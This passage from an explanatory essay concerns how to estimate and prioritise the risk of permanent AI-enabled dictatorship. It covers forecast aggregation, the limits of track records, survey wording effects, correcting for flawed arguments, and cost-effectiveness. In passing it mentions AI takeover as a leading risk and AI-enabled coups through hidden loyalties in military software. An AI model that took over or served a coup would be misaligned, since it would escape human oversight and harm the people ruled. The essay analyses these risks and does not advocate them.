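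That last difference would matter a lot for permanent dictatorship, where almost all the evidence consists of arguments with several steps. Sceptics can fairly point out that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. But people who predict something unprecedented have to explain why the future will differ from the past, so they need longer arguments than their opponents even when they are right.

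The two groups came much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of outcomes over a longer period. This question asked for the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would have severe negative effects on humanity through extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, whereas their estimates for a catastrophe this century differed by a factor of more than 160.

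Only the low well-being part of this question could include a dictatorship, but nobody can tell how much of the 30% or 40% comes from that part. It might count a brutal regime that lasted fifty years, and it would leave out a permanent one that kept its subjects content. The agreement does suggest that a panel on stable totalitarianism should ask about several time windows, because two groups that seem far apart on the danger may mostly disagree about its timing.

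### Degrees of concern

Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people but require less thought from each. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that more than half of the respondents thought authoritarian control of populations through AI deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

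"More than half" is a share of researchers, not a probability. Concern depends on both how likely something is and how bad it would be, so a person might be extremely concerned about a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. Another might give the same answer because she is sure that governments will keep using facial recognition against protesters, as the Chinese authorities already do, even though she expects those governments to fall eventually. The survey counts them together, although only the first is worried about stable totalitarianism. AI Impacts did ask the same respondents for the probability of human extinction.

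Even when researchers give numbers, the numbers depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites two questions from the 2023 survey. Researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for when AI would fully automate human labour. The second question covers use as well as ability, but few people would have guessed that this would add 69 years. Answers might differ just as much between a survey that asked for the probability of "authoritarian control" and one that asked about "a government that no one can remove".

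### Combining the answers

The method used to combine a panel's estimates into one number can matter more than the estimates themselves, for example if three forecasters put the chance of a permanent dictatorship this century at 0.01%, 1% and 20%.

The mean is (0.01% + 1% + 20%) / 3, or about 7%. The median is 1%. A third method is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), so the three forecasters' odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101 and 0.25. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives

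(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0063,

which converts back to a probability of about 0.63%. The highest of the three results is eleven times the lowest.

The methods also respond differently when one forecaster changes her mind:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.63% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 60% | 20.3% | 1% | 1.1% |

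The mean barely changes whether the least worried forecaster says 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, but it depends heavily on the most worried forecaster's answer. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which limits the influence of careless answers but also of well-informed forecasters at the extremes.

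The best method depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them has the right model of the world and nobody knows which, the mean is correct, for the same reason it gave fair odds on the bag of coins. If they all have much the same evidence and each has misjudged it a little in one direction or the other, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. Another advantage of the geometric mean is that if a discovery triples every forecaster's odds, the combined odds triple too, which isn't true of the mean.

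Another advantage of the mean is that it keeps the probabilities of a question's possible outcomes adding up to 100%, which the median may not. Suppose each of three forecasters is 98% sure of a different outcome and gives the other two 1% each. The median for every outcome is then 1%, so the medians add up to only 3%. Murphy and colleagues report medians for most LEAP questions but use averages where the answers have to add up.

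No formula for combining forecasts helps much when a panel has split into two camps. The two groups' final medians in the adversarial collaboration were 20% and 0.12%. The mean of these is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7%. Both groups had spent weeks on the question, and neither group would accept either number. A reader learns more from both medians and each group's reasons for rejecting the other's.

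## Why estimates of rare and distant catastrophes are hard to trust

Nobody has a long enough record of forecasting events that happen once in many centuries, if ever. So when one group of forecasters estimates 20% and another 0.12%, readers can't choose between them by checking which has been right more often, as they could with forecasts of weather or elections.

### How little a clean record can rule out

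Suppose an event has the same chance *p* in each of *n* comparable cases. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that still fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians often set this expression equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its chance per case is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a 1% chance therefore takes about 300 cases without the event, and ruling out a 1 in 30,000 chance takes about 90,000. No world tyranny has arisen in the 126 years since 1900, which gives an upper bound of about 2.4% a year. That bound is compatible with a 90% chance of a world tyranny within a century.

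According to the blog post *odds guessing experiment* (2008), floods did not kill 1,000 people in the United States in any year from 1903 to 2002. A hundred years without such a disaster still leave an upper bound of about 3% on its annual probability, so the record gave no grounds in 2002 for calling one impossible. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina killed well over 1,000 people, many of whom drowned.

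Forecasters' records have the same limits. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, with those chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true chance. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between the probability and the result, it would take about a trillion.

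These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck accounts for most of the difference in their scores. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the 1% where the second forecaster rounded up. The number of questions needed would then fall to roughly 100,000 under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would be long shots, so a contest made up entirely of long shots could reveal her overestimation in about that many questions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of overestimation undetectable.

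The contest would still need a thousand unrelated rare events whose outcomes would be known soon, and far more to distinguish 1 in 30,000 from 1 in 100,000. Skill at forecasting those events would also have to carry over to permanent dictatorship. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her excellent record on elections wouldn't persuade anyone to believe her. Distance in time is also a problem. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* reports that superforecasters did much worse on questions more than 12 months ahead.

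### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

Prediction markets pay people for being right, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus therefore asks users to answer its question on extinction by 2100 in good faith. A correct bet on a permanent dictatorship might also go unpaid, because the dictator could close the market.

*An Analysis and Evaluation* (Beard, Rowe and Fox) suggests running prediction markets on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the moon's orbit, instead of on the catastrophes themselves. For dictatorship, traders could bet on whether anyone will attempt a coup with autonomous weapons in the next five years. That bet would have a clear outcome, but forecasters would still need an argument for how many such attempts lead to permanent rule.

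Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. They illustrate the danger with three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win only if their answers match. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

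They also give a more general model. A forecaster wants her answer *f* to be close to the truth, *θ*, and to the average of the other answers, *m*. If she gives these aims weights *α* and *π*, her best answer is

*f* = (*α* E[*θ*] + *π* E[*m*]) / (*α* + *π*),

where E[ ] means her best guess. If everyone's private evidence is as likely to be too high as too low, her best guess about the others is the same as her best guess about the truth, so she reports what she believes. If she thinks the others share a bias, the prize gives her a reason to move towards it. Karger and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to expect bias from people with strong track records. This is less reassuring for questions about the year 2100, because those people earned their records on short-range questions.

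Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with ten questions about what things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices would be like at the end of that month. After exclusions, they had 1,284 online participants, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the five people with the best Brier scores each won $100. In another, the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters each won $100. The third group entered a lottery for the same prizes.

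| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

The errors are on a standardised scale. The gap between reciprocal and Brier scoring could easily be due to chance, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring. These results suggest that predicting other people's answers can motivate people about as well as predicting events. But participants could look up plenty of evidence on these questions, and all the answers would be known in less than a month, so the experiment can't show that the method works when evidence is scarce.

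Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection and add that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public. Forecasters in a later tournament could start from those medians and adjust them a little, since others might do the same. Their answers would move closer together without becoming more accurate.

Reciprocal scoring can still help with questions about policy. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance of an AI-enabled coup if parliament passes a law against hidden loyalties in military software, and the chance if it doesn't. They might give a higher estimate for the case where it passes even if they think the law helps, because parliament is more likely to pass it when a coup looks likely. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and nothing else changed. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so some form of peer scoring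 may be the only way to reward the answers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using similar methods to reward good explanations and useful questions. They argue that this would be worth doing even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

### How the wording changes the answer

People usually treat a very small probability as zero until someone asks them about it, and then they tend to overestimate it. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the 2022 tournament, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because measuring the belief changes it. A survey on permanent dictatorship could therefore raise people's estimates just by making them think about the subject.

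Detail can also raise an estimate, through the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, yet *odds guessing experiment* reports typical answers of 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe. A vivid account of how a president might use loyal AI systems to stay in power could have the same effect.

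Dividing an event into its parts, called unpacking, can raise estimates of its probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students put the share of American deaths due to natural causes at 58%. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. Forecasters who estimate each route to dictatorship separately and add the results may overestimate the total in the same way. But a forecaster who considers only the general category may forget some routes, so unpacking can also correct an estimate that was too low.

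The choice between percentages and odds can have a much larger effect. The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a survey of the public in which people who gave the risk of extinction as "1 in so many" gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. A difference of that size turns 5% into 1 in 20 million.

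One explanation for why people give lower probabilities as odds than as percentages is that they mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, but associate "1 in a million" with lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might answer 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other. Others in the discussion suspected that the examples of very unlikely events in the odds question may have lowered the answers. One of them proposed a survey that would swap the kinds of examples, using very rare events such as death by lightning for percentages and ordinary ones such as the roll of a die for odds.

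An employee of the Institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it probably affected the tournament's participants less, because many of the experts already had well-considered opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. The Institute could test this by randomly assigning experts to the two formats. Until someone does, a number such as 0.3% might partly reflect its author's choice to use percentages.

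### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, or to forecasting such events as an academic exercise. But they think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification, and they see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

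A forecaster can argue inductively, from past cases. Car insurers do this well, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they compare. Forecasts of political events are less reliable because it is less clear which past cases to use. Someone predicting whether Greece would leave the euro could have compared it with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from treaties. Extinction through AI is much less like any past event. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

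The second way is to deduce the estimate from a reliable theory. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand how an asteroid's size relates to how often asteroids of that size hit the Earth, and they have data from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government.

Forecasters with neither comparable cases nor a theory must rely on subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", because the forecasters have nothing to base that judgment on. They point to the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a risk estimate at least a hundred times that of a superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

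The estimates may also be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. The tournament may have had a similar problem, since 51% of its experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter guessed that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

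Their other reason for suspecting that the estimates are inflated is weaker. They argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. But they acknowledge in a footnote that she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range. The mean gives fair betting odds, so reporting it is not a bias, even when it is well above the median.

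### Which parts of the argument survive

The most common reply is that a government still has to act even if it refuses to use a probability estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials. It argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is an option.

Suppose a government could spend £100 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a loss it values at £1 trillion. On those figures the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 0.02%. A minister who rejects it because nobody knows the risk is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

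This shows that decisions depend on probabilities even when no one states them, so a vague refusal deserves as much scrutiny as a made-up number. The available estimates may still be poor, and the minister may have other reasons, such as the difficulty of defending the spending to voters who reject the estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay pointed out that uncertainty about the risk is also a problem for their own argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked whether policies should have to work well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, so they examine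 why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. That principle concerns who has to justify a policy and is not evidence that the risk is small.

Their essay doesn't discuss dictatorship, for which the principle has different consequences. Many proposed safeguards would limit the freedom of rulers instead of citizens, for example by making military AI systems answer to many people. A liberal state can justify such limits without estimating the probability of permanent tyranny, since ordinary abuse of power is reason enough. The objection is stronger against measures such as a ban on publishing AI models, which would burden many people who have no wish to seize power.

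Their complaint that comparable cases are lacking is also only partly true of dictatorship. Coups, failed democracies and long-lived autocracies provide a good deal of evidence about how a tyranny might begin, but almost none about whether AI could make it permanent. Someone could reasonably use numerical estimates for the steps that lead to a dictatorship and have little faith in any estimate of whether it would last for ever.

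On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 0.3% is not a measurement, and that no government should restrict people's freedom because of it alone. They are less convincing when they suggest giving up on quantification. They complain that officials turn numbers back into vague impressions, and mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist with a 15% estimate of doom. But without the number, nobody would have known that her optimism allowed for such a high chance of doom.

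### When the argument itself is wrong

Every calculated probability depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated probability is tiny. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

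A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Ord and his co-authors suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Take an argument that puts the risk of permanent dictatorship at 1 in 30,000, as Clare's first calculation did. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. Then

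P(*X*) = (1/30,000 × 0.9) + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.00003 + 0.001 = 0.00103,

or about 1 in 1,000. Roughly 97% of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Anyone who wants to improve the estimate should therefore examine the argument before trying to refine the 1 in 30,000.

The result depends heavily on the two added guesses:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% |
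|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 970 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 200 |

Ord and colleagues look for evidence of how often arguments fail. Journals retract about 1 in 16,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious errors are probably more common. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

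To judge a particular argument, Ord and his co-authors divide its soundness into three parts: an adequate background theory (*T*), an adequate model based on it (*M*) and correct calculations (*C*). They assume that arithmetic errors are independent of the other two, so

P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M*|*T*) × P(*C*).

For Clare's estimates, *C* is hardly in doubt, because the calculation only multiplies three numbers. The theory includes the assumption that threatened countries will resist a would-be world ruler, and the model is the choice of three steps and their probabilities. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate and the model an 80% chance given the theory, the argument has a 28% chance of being flawed. Those percentages are invented, but Clare later changed the steps and raised the estimate about a hundredfold, so a 10% chance of a flaw looks too low for the first version.

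Allowing for error raises a probability when the original figure is so low that almost any alternative is higher, but it usually lowers a high estimate. If there is an even chance that Davidson's 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States rests on a bad argument, and the risk in that case is the 2% he attributes to existing political trends, the combined estimate is 6%. The correction matters most for tiny probabilities, because changing 10% to 10.001% makes no practical difference.

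Not every tiny probability needs correcting. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has a ticket in a huge lottery. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think someone rigged it for Bob than for anybody else, so his chance of winning stays the same. The possibility that an argument is wrong raises the risk only if the outcome would be more likely when the argument fails. For example, if dictatorship is thought improbable because other countries would resist, the risk rises because dictatorship would be easier without that resistance. The chance that one particular unknown citizen will become the permanent ruler of the world would not need this correction.

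Physicists faced this problem when critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. One reassuring argument was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions without harm. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. No human argument is that reliable. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, that chance would be more than a billion billion billion times larger than Mangano's figure. This makes 10^−40 useless as an overall estimate, but it doesn't make the collider dangerous, because the disaster could still be extremely unlikely if the argument failed.

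If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. In the dictatorship example, adding a second independent argument would reduce the estimated risk from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,500. But independent arguments are hard to find here, because most arguments that the risk is low depend in some way on other people resisting.

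The weak point of the method is P(*X*|not *A*), the risk if the argument is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so the corrected figure always includes a guess. This is true of the 1%. But leaving out the correction is a worse guess, because it treats the argument as certainly sound.

### How the available methods compare

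Beard, Rowe and Fox rated ten methods that researchers have used to estimate the probability of existential catastrophes. Their criteria were rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
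| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averages weighted by skill | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
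| Structured expert panels | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' informal opinions, since nobody can measure how accurate a method is for events that have never happened. Still, they help explain why estimates of permanent dictatorship are so rough. The best-rated method adapts a large existing model, as climate scientists can, but no such model of world politics exists. Most published figures come from one person's judgment, sometimes combined with a short chain of steps. Relying on judgment is common for other risks too. Of the 66 sources that Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

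Researchers can disagree widely even when they use a clear model. Two groups estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a global pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that the infection would escape, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

A Bayesian network could improve on such chains because it represents how each factor depends on the others. For example, the chance that a coup succeeds could depend on whether the army is automated, whether outsiders have inspected its software, whether rival companies have equally good AI and whether foreign governments would intervene. With four yes-or-no factors, though, the forecaster has to estimate 16 probabilities for that one outcome herself, because the network only keeps her estimates consistent with each other.

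Beard, Rowe and Fox especially want more structured expert panels. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol, they discuss their disagreements directly before giving final answers in private, and they aren't pushed towards consensus. Participants in the 2022 tournament, held after the paper came out, also discussed their forecasts, but the forecasts of its AI experts and superforecasters still differed widely.

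Careful questioning can get useful answers from people who would otherwise refuse. David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, and they said it could not happen. He asked for a fundamental reason why not, then had them imagine what such a disease would be like. Most then gave estimates that agreed reasonably well. One still called it impossible, but now explained that public health services would always stop it. Political scientists who dismiss permanent dictatorship might respond the same way. An interviewer would have to be careful, because imagining an unlikely event can also lead people to overestimate its probability.

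Beard, Rowe and Fox also recommend the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's practice of stating how likely something is separately from how confident the panel is in that judgment. Forecasters of dictatorship could easily do the same. If Clare's first estimate had read "about 1 in 30,000, with very low confidence", fewer readers would have been surprised when it rose to 1 in 330.

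## From a probability to a priority

Suppose a minister accepts the estimate by 80,000 Hours that the risk of stable totalitarianism over the next century is about 0.3%. She still can't tell whether to spend anything on it. An action is worth taking only if it lowers the probability of the loss by enough to justify its cost:

value = (probability without the action − probability with it) × size of the loss − cost.

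Her decision therefore depends less on how high the risk is than on how far she can move it.

### Comparing changes in risk

Cutting a 0.3% risk by a tenth lowers it by 0.03 percentage points, to 0.27%, while cutting a 10% risk by a hundredth lowers it by 0.1 points, to 9.9%. If the two losses are equally bad, the second cut prevents more than three times as much expected harm, even though it is proportionally smaller. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that "a 20% reduction" can mean a fall from 10% to 8% or from 30% to 10%. Anyone comparing safeguards should therefore express all the reductions in percentage points.

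The losses also have to be comparable. Davidson's rough 10% is for a coup in the United States, not for lasting rule. If 30% of such coups led to lasting rule, lowering the coup risk by 0.1 points would lower the risk of a lasting dictatorship by 0.03 points, exactly as much as the other action. (This ignores the harm that shorter dictatorships do.)

Cost can change the order again. If the 0.03-point cut costs $10 million and the 0.1-point cut costs $50 million, each million dollars buys 0.003 points of the first and 0.002 of the second. If the budget is fixed and there are other projects of both kinds to fund, the minister should start with the smaller risk.

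### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, their neglectedness and their solvability. In the standard version of this framework, the three factors multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

The middle terms cancel. The last factor is neglectedness, because an extra million dollars is a large percentage increase in funding for a tiny field but a negligible one for a huge field.

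Stable totalitarianism would do harm on a large scale. 80,000 Hours notes that totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in less than a century, and that a stable one would also end any hope of improvement. It doubts that stable totalitarianism is among the world's most important problems only because the probability is low.

On neglectedness, 80,000 Hours knows of nobody who works entirely on stable totalitarianism, and it puts annual spending on related work, such as protecting democratic institutions, at $10 million to $100 million. It also considers counting some of the military spending of NATO countries, almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, since those countries have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Counting just 1% of that would add $12 billion, which would make the field at least 120 times larger and an extra dollar correspondingly less useful. But 80,000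 Hours argues that almost none of the institutions spending this money are thinking about a technological breakthrough that brings back large-scale conquest and makes it permanent. That seems a good reason to leave out most of the $1.2 trillion, although armies may deter a conqueror even if their leaders have never considered that possibility.

The problem rates lowest on solvability, because hardly anyone can influence the wars, rebellions and deaths that have ended such regimes. 80,000 Hours suggests working on AI governance, defensive technologies, democratic institutions and the dangers of global coordination, but offers few concrete projects.

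80,000 Hours ranked the problem as an "emerging challenge", meaning that it might be extremely pressing but its nature is unclear. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours listed "extreme power concentration" among its core problems, alongside engineered pandemics and great power conflict. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* describes this as AI letting a small group amass huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else. Such a group need not be totalitarian or rule for ever, so the higher ranking doesn't mean that 80,000 Hours has raised its 0.3% estimate.

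Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups are perhaps the second most important risk from AI, after a takeover by AI itself. Because so few people work on coups, he thinks additional effort on them matters more than additional effort on AI takeover. He also ranks coups above AI-assisted bioterrorism, though he hadn't thought about that comparison in depth, because very few people want to kill everyone but many want more power, and some of those will control advanced AI. His ranking depends on work on coups being about as likely to succeed as work on the other risks, which is hard to know when so few people have tried.

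### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

Caplan gave a simple way to price small changes in risk on Econlib in 2008. If a life is worth $10 million, a standard figure at the time, then exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death has an expected cost of

7,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × $10 million = $70 billion.

Eliminating that risk is worth $70 billion, so a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so is worth $70,000, which he called "not bad for a couple months' research". He added that no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million threat to his own life. The two remarks are consistent because $70 billion is only $10 per person.

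The method stops working for larger risks. Valuing the 0.03-point reduction the same way, as if tyranny killed everyone, gives $21 trillion, or $3,000 per person, which billions of people could not pay. The $10 million figure comes from what people in rich countries pay to avoid small dangers, and multiplying it by the whole population gives a sum hundreds of times larger than the world's annual output. On the other hand, Caplan's calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, who would be most of the victims of a regime that lasted a thousand years.

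The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) do this more carefully in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They model a planner who weighs the wealth that advanced AI could bring against the chance that it destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might refuse to develop the technology at all if some risk of extinction remained. This refusal is ruled out only if extra wealth can keep adding to people's wellbeing without limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. Growiec and Prettner leave out deliberate misuse by people, so their model doesn't estimate how much to spend on reducing the risk of dictatorship. The minister also still needs evidence that a particular safeguard works, which the planner's willingness to pay doesn't provide.

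### Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction

80,000 Hours writes that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or even worse. Both are possible, depending on the regime. The comparison below uses a scale of value where extinction is 0 and a free, flourishing future is 100. The figures for the regimes are invented.

| Future | Value | Loss compared with a free future |
|---|---|---|
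| Prosperous but unfree | 60 | 40 |
| Extinction | 0 | 100 |
| Harsh, with lives barely worth living | 5 | 95 |
| Systematically cruel | −50 | 150 |

A tyranny is worse than extinction only if its value is below zero, meaning that it is worse than nothing. The first regime in the table is a terrible waste, but extinction would be far worse.

The scale assumes that creating happy people is good, and Greaves pointed out that some philosophers doubt this. Someone who doubts it will regard extinction as bad mainly for the people who die in it, and may think the harsh regime much worse than a painless extinction. So people who agree about what life under the regime would be like can still disagree about whether it is slightly better than extinction or much worse.

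An older profile by 80,000 Hours suggests that if the regime also ruled over simulated beings, they might be easier to tyrannise than people, because the rulers could reset the simulation to an earlier point whenever they began to lose control. That could make the regime last much longer.

Tyranny, unlike extinction, leaves some chance of escape, but escape doesn't necessarily make up for the loss. In a passage that the older profile quotes, Ord says that a dystopia can count as an existential catastrophe even if it is possible to break out of it. It counts if, when the regime ends, the odds that humanity will collapse or die out rather than fulfil its potential are much higher than they were before. If all humanity's chances remain open, he calls the period "a dark age in our story". A thousand-year regime that ended in a free and healthy society would be a dark age, while one that exhausted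 the planet before it fell might be an existential catastrophe.

### How long the difference lasts

Preventing a tyranny does good only for as long as the world would otherwise have been worse. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney accounts for this when valuing actions that affect the far future. If an action today keeps the world free, later events could still cancel the difference it makes. The tyranny might have fallen anyway, another tyranny might arise in the free world, or something might wipe out humanity in either case. Each century brings some chance of such an event, so the expected benefit shrinks over time, even if nobody can foresee which one will happen.

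Let *f* be the chance per century that the regime would have fallen and left a free society, *t* the chance that a free world later falls under another permanent tyranny, and *e* the chance of extinction, assuming that it would strike either world at the same time. When these chances are small, the difference lasts on average for about

1/(*f* + *t* + *e*) centuries.

| | Regime has a 10% chance of falling each century | Regime never falls |
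|---|---|---|
| Other events total 6% per century | About 6 centuries | About 17 centuries |
| Other events total 0.1% per century | About 10 centuries | 1,000 centuries |

A regime with a 10% chance of falling each century lasts about a thousand years on average. Making it permanent multiplies the expected loss by less than three in a dangerous world and by about a hundred in a very safe one. So whether a tyranny would last for ever matters most to people who think the future is otherwise secure.

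Thorstad makes a similar point about extinction. If every century has the same risk *r*, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is the sum of (1 − *r*)^*i* over all future centuries. Divide *r* into a biological risk *b* and everything else. With a population of ten billion, cutting *b* by 1% in every century of the next million years adds roughly

10^12 × 0.01*b* / (*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)) years of life.

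Because *r* appears twice in the denominator, a high total risk sharply reduces the value of tackling any one part of it. For example, biosecurity may save people this century who then die of something else in the next.

Thorstad applies this to an earlier estimate of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. On the estimate's most favourable assumptions, the programme would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. With a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the risk only in the present century, which he thinks is more realistic, the cost is $250 to $1,000. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

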